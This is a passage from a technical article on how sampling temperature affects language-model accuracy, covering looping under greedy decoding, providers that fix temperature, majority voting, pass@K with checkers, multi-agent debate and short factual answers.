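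*Beyond Sharpening* found a similar gap for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on a set of 300 MATH problems (m300). Greedy decoding solved 61.7% of them. Average accuracy over 16 samples per problem was 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6 and 71.4% at 1.0. The difference between greedy decoding and 0.6 is about three standard errors, even without pairing the results by problem, and about six times the difference between 0.6 and 1.0.

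Compressed models can loop even more. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 that store each weight in 2 bits instead of the usual 16. The table compares greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6. The test is apparently MATH-500, since the scores at 0.6 match the paper's results for it.

| Model (2-bit) | Temperature | Accuracy | Answers with loops | Answers that reached the limit | Average tokens |
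|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

For the larger model, the fall in loops is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 4.4-point accuracy gain comes from one run at each temperature and is only about two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. A temperature of 0.6 made almost no difference to the smaller model, which compression had damaged so badly that it still looped on nearly every problem. At 16 bits, both models scored above 92% on MATH-500 at the same temperature.

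Greedy decoding doesn't hurt every reasoning model this much. In Salah and Muneer's experiment, Grok-4.1 with reasoning on did about as well at temperature zero as at 1.0. The test was too small to rule out a modest loss, but if the model had looped on half its answers at temperature zero, its score would almost certainly have been much lower.

### Unfinished answers or worse reasoning

Greedy decoding can fail because the model makes a mistake or because it never reaches an answer. If most failures are unfinished answers, a user could recover some of the lost accuracy by stopping the model and asking for its best guess.

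*Beyond Sharpening* reports that 92% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's failures under greedy decoding hit the length limit, so the answers were unfinished. If that share holds for the 300 MATH problems, the model left about 35% of them unfinished and gave a complete but wrong answer to 3%. Unfinished answers could therefore account for all of the 11.6-point gap between greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.6.

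The results of Roush and colleagues fit this explanation. At least half the greedy answers looped. If every looping answer was marked wrong, then at least 61% of the answers that didn't loop were right on AIME and HMMT, and at least 84% on AIME and MATH-500. But models tend to finish the easier problems, so these figures don't show that they would have solved the others if they hadn't looped.

A more direct test is to interrupt the model at the length limit and make it answer. *Beyond Sharpening* did this with answers sampled at temperature 0.6, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.2%, so sampling also loses about 7 points to unfinished answers. The paper used the check mainly to compare models before and after further training. It gives no score for greedy decoding with forced answers, so it doesn't show how much of the greedy loss they would recover.

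The paper reports that 54.8% of the greedy failures that hit the limit became correct when the experimenters made the model answer at some earlier point in its reasoning. This would raise greedy decoding's accuracy on the 300 problems to about 81%, level with the forced score for sampling. That estimate is generous, because a problem apparently counted as solved if any of several stopping points gave the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the right answer has to choose one stopping point, and would solve fewer problems.

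A training method in the same paper, designed to make the model answer in time, reduced the share of greedy answers cut off at 8,192 tokens from 25.4% to 16.9%. With greedy decoding, the resulting model scored 5.2 to 7.0 points higher than one trained in the standard way, but when both were forced to answer at a temperature of 0.6, their scores were within half a point of each other. The gain under greedy decoding therefore probably came from finishing more often, although the second comparison also changed the temperature.

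Finishing more answers helped the 2-bit Qwen3-32B much less. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced the share of answers that reached the length limit by 13 points but raised accuracy by only 4.4 points. Under greedy decoding, the model probably left many problems unfinished that it would have got wrong anyway.

Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish loops that begin after the model has stated an answer from loops that begin before it has found one. Returning the earlier answer can fix only the first kind. Their remedy does this and reruns the remaining problems on the 16-bit model. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the 2-bit Qwen3-8B from 17.2% to 74.2% and that of the 2-bit Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 73.2%. Some of that gain comes from the 16-bit model, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the 2-bit models had already found.

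A longer token limit doesn't help a model that is looping. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit Qwen3-32B became more accurate, while the 2-bit version wrote far more text but barely changed in accuracy.

Breaking the loop may not be enough either, because a model that leaves a loop doesn't necessarily go on to write anything useful. Roush and colleagues had models continue stories for 16,000 tokens and added a penalty that makes repeated phrases less probable. At T = 1, the penalty reduced the share of texts ending in a loop from 95–100% to 27–38%, but a grading model's quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10. Stories differ from math problems, though, and the experimenters prevented the models from stopping, which encourages loops.

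### High temperatures in long answers

When the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.3 with top-p sampling, the models tested by Roush and colleagues lost 10 points on AIME and HMMT, and 18 points on AIME and MATH-500. In Tan and colleagues' GSM8K results, models writing short solutions with a slightly stricter top-p lost only 1 to 10 points between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5.

Response length probably explains much of the difference. If a higher temperature raises the per-token chance of an unrecoverable error from 0.005% to 0.025%, the share of answers without such an error falls from 99% to 95% at 200 tokens, but from 37% to 0.7% at 20,000.

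Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Roush and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy with top-p sampling fell from 60.9% at temperature 1.0 to 50.6% at 1.3. Qwen3.6-27B fell only from 49.1% to 46.3%, but it ran out of tokens on about half its answers at every temperature, which may have hidden some of the effect. Stricter truncation prevented most of the loss. With top-n-sigma truncation, accuracy on both sets of math problems stayed within one percentage point of its level at temperature 1.0.

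The evidence is mixed on whether a temperature of 0.6 gives higher accuracy than 1.0. With top-p sampling, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on AIME and HMMT by 4.9 points, which is between two and three standard errors if the answers are independent. On AIME and MATH-500, accuracy fell by 0.1 points. For small open-weight models, 0.6 therefore looks slightly safer than 1.0, and both are much better than zero.

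### What developers recommend

DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for its reasoning model R1, preferably 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. Qwen3's developers also recommend 0.6 when the model reasons before answering, and warn against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. The experiments above support both recommendations.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex math and reasoning tasks. The guide gives no measurements, so it's unclear how large the loss is or whether 0.6 is much worse than 1.0. The warning is plausible given how smaller models behave, but those models did well at 0.6.

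The two recommendations don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of a temperature depends on the size of a model's logits. If training multiplied all of a model's logits by 1.67, the new model at T = 1.0 would give the same probabilities as the old one at T = 0.6. At T = 0.6, the new model would behave like the old one at T = 0.36, which is much closer to greedy decoding.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Beyond Sharpening* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems and tested it on MATH-500. The model is small and writes ordinary short solutions, so the experiment tests the effect of training rather than of loops.

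| Temperature | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| 0.6 | 51.5% | 55.7% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 gained 12.7 points before training and 4.3 points after it. Training had already made the model favor its more likely answers, so lowering the temperature had less effect.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Some providers have gone further and fixed the temperature themselves. Google now ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k values that users send to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, which gives a release date of July 21, 2026, lists the fixed values as 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k. It also says that the service returns an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, which users could otherwise try as a way to stop loops. Google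 applies the same rules to all later Gemini releases and says that future generations will return an error for temperature, top-p and top-k values instead of ignoring them.

Anthropic returns an error if a user sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 presumably does the same, since Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the changes since Opus 5 and doesn't mention temperature. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, probably does too, but neither document confirms this. *Wrong and More Confident* reported that OpenAI's own service also rejects the temperature setting on its reasoning models.

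The table summarizes the rules for Google's and Anthropic's models, along with the default amount of reasoning.

| Model | Custom temperature | Default reasoning level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | accepted, but Google advises 1.0 | high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ignored | minimal |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | ignored | medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | error | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | probably an error | medium |

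A temperature setting that is silently ignored is more likely to mislead an experimenter than one that returns an error. Someone who runs a temperature sweep on Gemini 3.6 Flash will get several runs at 1.0 and no warning. The scores will differ only by chance, and the experimenter may conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model. If they report the best of these runs, the score will be too high on average.

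Intermediary services can also hide the rule. OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program that sets them may therefore run without an error through one service and fail through another, although the model samples the same way in both cases. It's worth checking the documentation of both the model's developer and any intermediary service before trusting a temperature sweep.

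### Why providers removed the setting

Google advises keeping Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 because, it says, it optimized the model's reasoning for that value. It also warns that lower values risk looping and worse math. But Google doesn't explain in its later notes why it is removing the setting, and Anthropic gives no reason for the rule in its notes for users moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.

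The simplest explanation is that providers fix these settings to stop users from accidentally reducing accuracy. Many older guides recommend a temperature of zero for factual or mathematical work, but following that advice with a model prone to loops would give users worse answers and make them pay for thousands of useless tokens.

Training may also have made the setting less useful. Developers can choose a sampling temperature, train the model to do well at it, and serve the model at that same temperature. *Beyond Sharpening* shows that training can have some of the same effect as lowering the temperature, but its results come from one small model and aren't evidence of how Google or Anthropic made their decisions. The companies might also have wanted to simplify their serving software or make it harder for competitors to train on their models' outputs, but these are guesses.

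### System instructions and reasoning effort

Google tells users who want more consistent answers to write a system instruction with explicit rules for their task. This can work because a prompt changes the logits themselves. In the three-answer example from the first section, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two runs agree 38% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises agreement from 38% to 50%. An instruction that changed the probabilities to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would raise agreement to 82% without lowering the temperature.

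The model still samples, so an instruction can't guarantee identical answers. An instruction can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, if the model's most frequent answer is wrong. A rule such as "round to two decimal places" removes harmless variation in format, but it doesn't help when the model switches between two methods of solving the problem from one run to the next.

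Reasoning effort is the other control that remains. Google calls it the thinking level and offers up to four settings, from minimal to high, which it describes as relative allowances rather than exact token limits. Anthropic offers five on Opus 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Users can no longer switch reasoning off on Opus 5.5, and Anthropic tells those who did to lower the effort instead.

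Unlike temperature, effort doesn't change how randomly the model samples, but it may well affect accuracy more. For Grok-4.1, turning reasoning on made a very large difference to accuracy, while changing the temperature had no clear effect. That experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the difference between two effort levels will usually be smaller.

Anthropic says the max effort level can help on the most demanding tasks but may bring diminishing returns, and that the model can overthink simpler ones. It recommends that users test several levels on their own problems. Such a test needs the same precautions as a temperature sweep, including paired comparisons and enough questions to detect a gain of the expected size.

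The length limit also matters again at high effort. On Claude models, it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, and Anthropic suggests starting with at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels. GPT-5's high-effort answers on AMO-Bench averaged more than 32,000 tokens, so a limit of 32,000 would have cut off many of them. An experimenter who raised the effort but not the limit could see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that extra reasoning had made the model worse.

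The same effort level doesn't mean the same thing from one model to the next. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Anthropic also lowered the default from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5, so anyone who compares the two models without setting the effort is comparing them at different levels.

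## Temperature when many answers are drawn

Users can also draw several answers to the same question and keep one. With majority voting, a program returns the most frequent answer. With a checker, such as a set of tests for code, it returns an answer that passes. Either way, the best temperature is usually higher than for a single answer, because extra answers help only if they differ from the first.

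### The arithmetic of several answers

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, the chance that K independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer to a question is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.1 and K = 5, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The formula applies to a single question, not to the average accuracy on a test. A model with a 10% chance on every question would be expected to solve 41% of them at least once in five answers, but a model that always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest stays at 10%.

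Majority voting raises the chance of getting whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model votes five times, with each vote having an independent probability p of being right. The right answer wins if it gets at least three votes. With p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the right answer wins 68% of the time. With p = 0.4, it wins 32% of the time. With enough votes, these figures approach 100% and 0%.

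The best temperature can therefore depend on how many answers the user draws and how the program picks one. Suppose 60% of a test's questions are easy for a model and 40% are hard, and each has two possible answers. At a low temperature, the model always solves the easy questions and never the hard ones. At a higher temperature, each answer it gives has a 90% chance of being correct on an easy question and a 10% chance on a hard one. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

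| Method | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60 | 58 |
| Majority vote of five | 60 | 60 |
| Five answers and a perfect checker | 60 | 76 |

The higher temperature lowers accuracy by two points when the model gives one answer, but raises it by 16 points when a checker selects from many answers. Voting only corrects mistakes on easy questions that the added randomness had caused.

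### Popular wrong answers

Most math problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps voting because wrong votes can split among them. Suppose each response has a 30% chance of being right. If all wrong responses give the same answer, voting among five responses lowers accuracy to 16%. If no two wrong responses agree, two right votes are enough to win, and accuracy rises to 54% (counting a one-in-five chance of picking the right answer when only one vote is right). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same explanation for the early success of voting, when 40 votes raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

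Temperature can change which answer is most common. In the earlier problem with three solution paths, the most likely path is wrong and the other two lead to the same right answer. The probability of the right answer is 39% at a temperature of 0.25 and 53% at 0.5. With many votes, accuracy would therefore be close to zero at 0.25 and close to 100% at 0.5.

Drawing more votes doesn't improve accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong, although the *Guide* also states that accuracy keeps improving with more votes. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers at temperature 0.7 to each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Each question has four options, so wrong answers can be split among only three. Compared with a single answer, a 64-way vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

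Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most losses were small and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. A question the model gets right 20% of the time can lose only 20 points, while one where the right answer is the most common, at 40%, can gain 60. The gain for Qwen is uncertain, though, because it came entirely from the 47 questions Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses. Accuracy on the other 151 stayed at 31.8%.

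Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers to the same problem match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, drawing eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five tests. It was also higher in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes often got wrong, so failing on different problems doesn't fully explain the difference.

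Voting still helps reasoning models. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight answers added 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 for those that didn't. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, since they already scored about 95% with one answer, but voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

### Choosing one temperature

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on temperature and voting. It tested 13 small models with majority voting on 200 MATH problems, and 13 on 100 MBPP programming problems, where unit tests checked the answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost on average at each fixed temperature, compared with each model's best temperature, when they drew 128 answers.

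| Temperature | MATH, voting | MBPP, unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 worked well for voting, and 0.9 worked well for the unit tests. Most of that difference probably comes from the tasks and models, since the best temperature for the same 13 models on MATH was only about 0.09 higher with a perfect checker than with voting. With a checker, one correct answer is enough, so wrong answers do less harm than they do in voting.

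Du and colleagues found that models trained specifically for the task did best at higher temperatures than general models did. They suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for task-trained models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones. On MATH, they sampled each token from only the 20 most probable, which excludes most nonsense, so the best temperatures might be lower without that limit.

They also propose a way to choose the temperature without knowing any correct answers, using entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. As the temperature rises, entropy grows slowly, then rises sharply as nonsense enters the text. The method picks the temperature at which the logarithm of entropy starts to curve upward, and adds 0.1 if there is a checker. It beat the best fixed temperature by about half a percentage point on MATH and by slightly less on MBPP. Without the added 0.1, it did slightly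 worse on MBPP than a fixed temperature of 0.9. For most users, a fixed temperature in the right range would do nearly as well.

The right temperature range also depends on how many answers are drawn. Orly and colleagues calculated pass@K from the success rates they had measured at each temperature. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B on programming questions, in percent. The last column gives the result when the K answers are divided among all 16 temperatures in the best possible way.

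| Answers (K) | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Even spread | Best single temperature | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 14.3 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 128 | 55.3 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 67.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 512 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

A temperature of 0.3 beats 1.0 by about four points when one answer is drawn, but trails it by 23 points when 512 are drawn. On MATH-500, drawing 1,024 answers instead of one raised the best temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 for Mistral 7B, 1.0 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.2 for GPT-OSS 20B. For Qwen3-8B it rose only from 0.9 to 1.0.

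### Spreading answers over several temperatures

If different problems need different temperatures, a user might do better by mixing temperatures, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) argue in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They tested four Qwen3 models on math, programming (LiveCodeBench) and puzzles about what characters believe (Hi-ToM). For each question they drew 1,024 answers at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer. The table shows the percentage of questions solved at least once, first at a temperature of 0.6 alone and then at any temperature.

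| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 | 97.0 → 97.8 | 32.6 → 40.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 → 36.7 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 88.1 → 94.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 | 71.5 → 82.5 |

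The average gain is 7.3 points, but the first figure in each pair is based on 1,024 answers per question and the second on about 12,300. The larger set includes the answers drawn at temperature 0.6, so its score could not have been lower than the first figure.

Wu and colleagues report one comparison with similar numbers of answers, for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. The model solved no more problems with 13,312 answers at a single temperature than with 1,024. When the answers were spread over several temperatures, it solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

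Drawing this many answers also makes lucky guesses more likely. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 check the reasoning on AIME problems that a model rarely solved, and it rejected the extra solutions that had appeared among the 13,312 answers. They describe no such check for Hi-ToM, where each question has only 15 options, and they acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve those puzzles for spurious reasons. Qwen3-1.7B's 18-point gain on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

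They also give an example of a problem that seems to need a particular temperature. When asked to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π, Qwen3-4B succeeded twice in 1,024 tries at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. But if its chance of success on each try were 0.2% at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 tries about 13% of the time. With twelve temperatures and many hard problems, some differences like this will arise by chance.

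Orly and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by finding the best mix of temperatures for each number of answers, K. Every fixed temperature scored about 10% lower than this mix for at least some values of K (in relative terms, so five points lower if the mix scored 50%). But tuning a single temperature to K recovered most of the gain, and all of it in the Mistral table. On MATH-500, they compared the mix with the best single temperature for four models and four values of K, and the mix was never ahead. This comparison slightly favors the single temperature, because they chose and scored it on the same questions but scored the mix on questions they hadn't used to choose it.

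A simple calculation shows why mixing temperatures adds so little. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, and the user can draw 100 answers per problem. Each answer has a 2% chance of being correct at the problem's own best temperature and almost none at the other's. Splitting the answers equally between the two temperatures gives each problem 50 useful tries and a 64% chance of at least one correct answer. If a temperature in between gives both problems a 1.5% chance per answer, using it for all 100 answers raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 78%. With a 0.5% chance per answer, it is only 39%. The two approaches break even at about 1%, so mixing helps only when the intermediate temperature cuts each problem's chance per answer to less than about half its best. For most pairs of similarly hard problems, some single temperature keeps both chances above that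 level.

Differences in difficulty between problems complicate the choice of temperature less than one might expect. With 100 answers, the model almost always solves a problem it has a 20% chance of solving per try, and almost never solves one with a 0.01% chance, whatever the temperature. Only the problems in between affect which temperature is best, and the same range of temperatures tends to work well for them.

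The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Spreading answers evenly across temperatures is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune the temperature, and in the Mistral table it does better than a fixed 0.3 when 16 or more answers are drawn. It might have done better if the range had stopped at 1.2, as Wu and colleagues' did, instead of 2.0. Orly and colleagues also left out questions with less than a 0.1% chance of success at every temperature, so their results don't rule out a benefit on the hardest problems.

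### Temperature in debates between models

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. If all the copies start with the same answer, they have little to debate, so raising the temperature seems an obvious way to vary their first answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B:

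| Temperature | Distinct answers among five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.45 | 75.3% |
| 1.2 | 1.42 | 73.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 made the answers more varied, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 did not. Their conclusion that a higher temperature does not bring more varied answers therefore holds only for the second step. Above 1.0, the model varied its wording and sometimes switched to Chinese or Korean, but often reached the same answer. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) similarly found that more varied text did not necessarily bring more varied answers on GSM8K. Methods that made ten responses less alike did not raise pass@10 above the 92.5% that ordinary sampling reached at a temperature of 1.2.

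Drawing ten answers and starting the debate with the five most varied did help. For Qwen, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91%. Much of that gain must come from drawing twice as many answers, because the selection keeps every distinct answer when there are five or fewer.

On math questions, ordinary debate was a poor use of the extra computation. Five rounds of debate on GSM8K scored 84.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 85.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, while a simple vote among five answers scored 90.8% and 87.0%.

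### Which gains need a checker

Wu and colleagues and Orly and colleagues report gains only in pass@K, so those gains require a checker that recognizes a correct answer. The MBPP results of Du and colleagues also require a checker, but their MATH results need only voting. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the difference between pass@K and voting accuracy as the room for improvement over voting, because it counts the questions where the model produced the right answer but the vote chose another.

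When right answers are rare, the checker must reject almost every wrong one. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 53% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 0.2% of the time, as in the sine problem at a temperature of 0.7, only 2% of the accepted answers are right. Even if the checker accepted only one wrong answer in 1,000, just two thirds of the accepted answers to that problem would be right. Unit tests or a proof checker may be strict enough, but a second language model reading the solution may not be.

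Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting a model's votes by how confident they seemed, using signals such as token probabilities and response length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

Voting can still reduce the computation needed for a search that uses a checker. Wu and colleagues stopped drawing answers to a question once the same answer made up at least 80% of those drawn at every temperature. Together with dropping the lowest temperatures, this cut the computation for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 by 54%, while the share of problems solved stayed at 97.8%.

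## Temperature and short factual answers

When a model answers a factual question from memory, greedy decoding should usually give the highest accuracy. How much a higher temperature lowers accuracy depends on how much probability the model assigns to its top answer. In the best recent comparison, four open-weight models lost almost no accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, while older and smaller models lost a lot by a temperature of 2.

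One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A model that replies with just a name needs only a few tokens, and the first one or two mostly determine which name it gives. For short factual answers like this, greedy decoding usually produces the most probable answer or something close to it, but it can miss that answer when several candidate names begin with the same token. On math problems, greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because many solutions lead to each answer.

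A short answer is also less likely to contain nonsense tokens. In the simple model of high-temperature collapse from the section on single math answers, a 200-token solution has a 32% chance of containing no nonsense tokens at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 97% for a five-token answer. At 1.5, the five-token answer still has a 47% chance, while the 200-token solution has practically none.

High temperatures therefore cause different errors in the two kinds of task. La Rosa found that six of thirteen small models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. More of their responses reached the length limit or contained no answer that the program could grade, while the share of completed wrong answers stayed flat or fell. A model that replies with a single name is very unlikely to reach the length limit, so it loses accuracy mainly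 by giving the wrong name.

Reasoning models blur this distinction, because they often write a long chain of thought before a factual answer too.

### An example with 100 questions

In the first section's three-answer example, a model gives its candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how many of 100 such questions it should get right if its first choice is right on 60 and its second choice on the other 40. The last column shows the results for a more confident model, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the same 60/40 split.

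| Temperature | Right among the 60 | Right among the 40 | Total | Total, confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 42 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 24.9 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 47.9 |

The first model loses 18 points between temperatures of 0 and 1 because, on every question, it gives half its probability to answers other than the most likely one. The confident model loses only 3.6 points, and almost nothing at a temperature of 0.5. A real model puts nearly all its probability on one answer for some questions and spreads it over several for others, so its loss depends on how many of each the test contains.

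The example assumes that the right answer is always the model's first or second choice, which favors sampling. If the model gave zero probability to the right answers to the other 40 questions, its total at T = 1 would be 30 instead of 42, and the confident model's would be 54.

Greedy decoding is more accurate here because of how expected accuracy works. At any temperature, it is the average of how often each candidate answer is right, weighted by the chance of drawing that answer, and an average can't be higher than its highest value. So if the model's first choice is right more often than any other, no temperature above zero can beat greedy decoding on average. Sampling could do better on questions where the second choice is right more often, such as a test built around popular misconceptions.

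### A test that could only show a fall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how reliably models answer factual questions as temperature rises. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from three public datasets, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The models had to answer from memory in at most five tokens. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2.

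Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model on every set. The two Llama models lost the most accuracy, over 60% in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B lost less. Fastowski and colleagues contrast this with the results of Renze and Guven, who found no significant effect of temperature on multiple-choice questions.

The design can't support that contrast. For each model and question set, the experimenters tested only 1,000 questions that the model had already answered correctly at temperature zero. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and was almost certain to fall.

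The same selection would distort the 100-question example. If an experimenter kept only the 60 questions that the first model gets right under greedy decoding, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% at T = 1, a loss of 50 points instead of 18. Keeping only the other 40 would make accuracy rise from 0% to 30%, and a higher temperature would seem to improve the model's recall.

The selection makes more sense for the question that Fastowski and colleagues set out to answer, which was how firmly a model holds the facts it knows. They define a fact's breaking temperature, t, as the lowest temperature at which the model gives the right answer less than half the time. They combine it with H, the entropy of the original answer on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly spread over ten tokens):

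f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

The robustness score is (f + 1) / (f + 2). A fact with zero entropy that breaks at 2.0, the highest temperature tested, scores 0.80, and one that never breaks scores 1. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.935, GPT-4o-mini 0.923, and the smallest Llama model 0.761. Since no broken fact can score above 0.80, at least two thirds of Qwen's facts and three fifths of GPT-4o-mini's never broke, assuming the same rule applied to all three sets. So even at a temperature of 2.0, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini still gave the right answer at least half the time on most of the facts they had started with.

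Numerical answers were the most robust and people's names were the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that a name usually takes more tokens than a year, which gives the model more chances to go wrong.

### Tests on unselected questions

A fair test has to include the questions that the model gets wrong at temperature zero. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a similar dataset, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Two were instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the third was Llama-3-8B-Base, which had no instruction tuning.

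Accuracy was lower at high temperatures for every model on both sets. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0, a drop far larger than chance would explain on 5,000 questions. But 2.0 is well above the temperatures most people use, so these two figures don't show how much accuracy changes between 0 and 1.

The grading was also poor. In a manual check of 1,200 grades, the program had missed about 30% of matches, often because the response was wordy or used a name missing from the list of accepted answers. Cacioli argues that these errors affect every temperature equally, because the same questions produce the same wordy answers. That seems doubtful at 2.0, where the wording varies much more, so the true fall may be smaller than 26 points.

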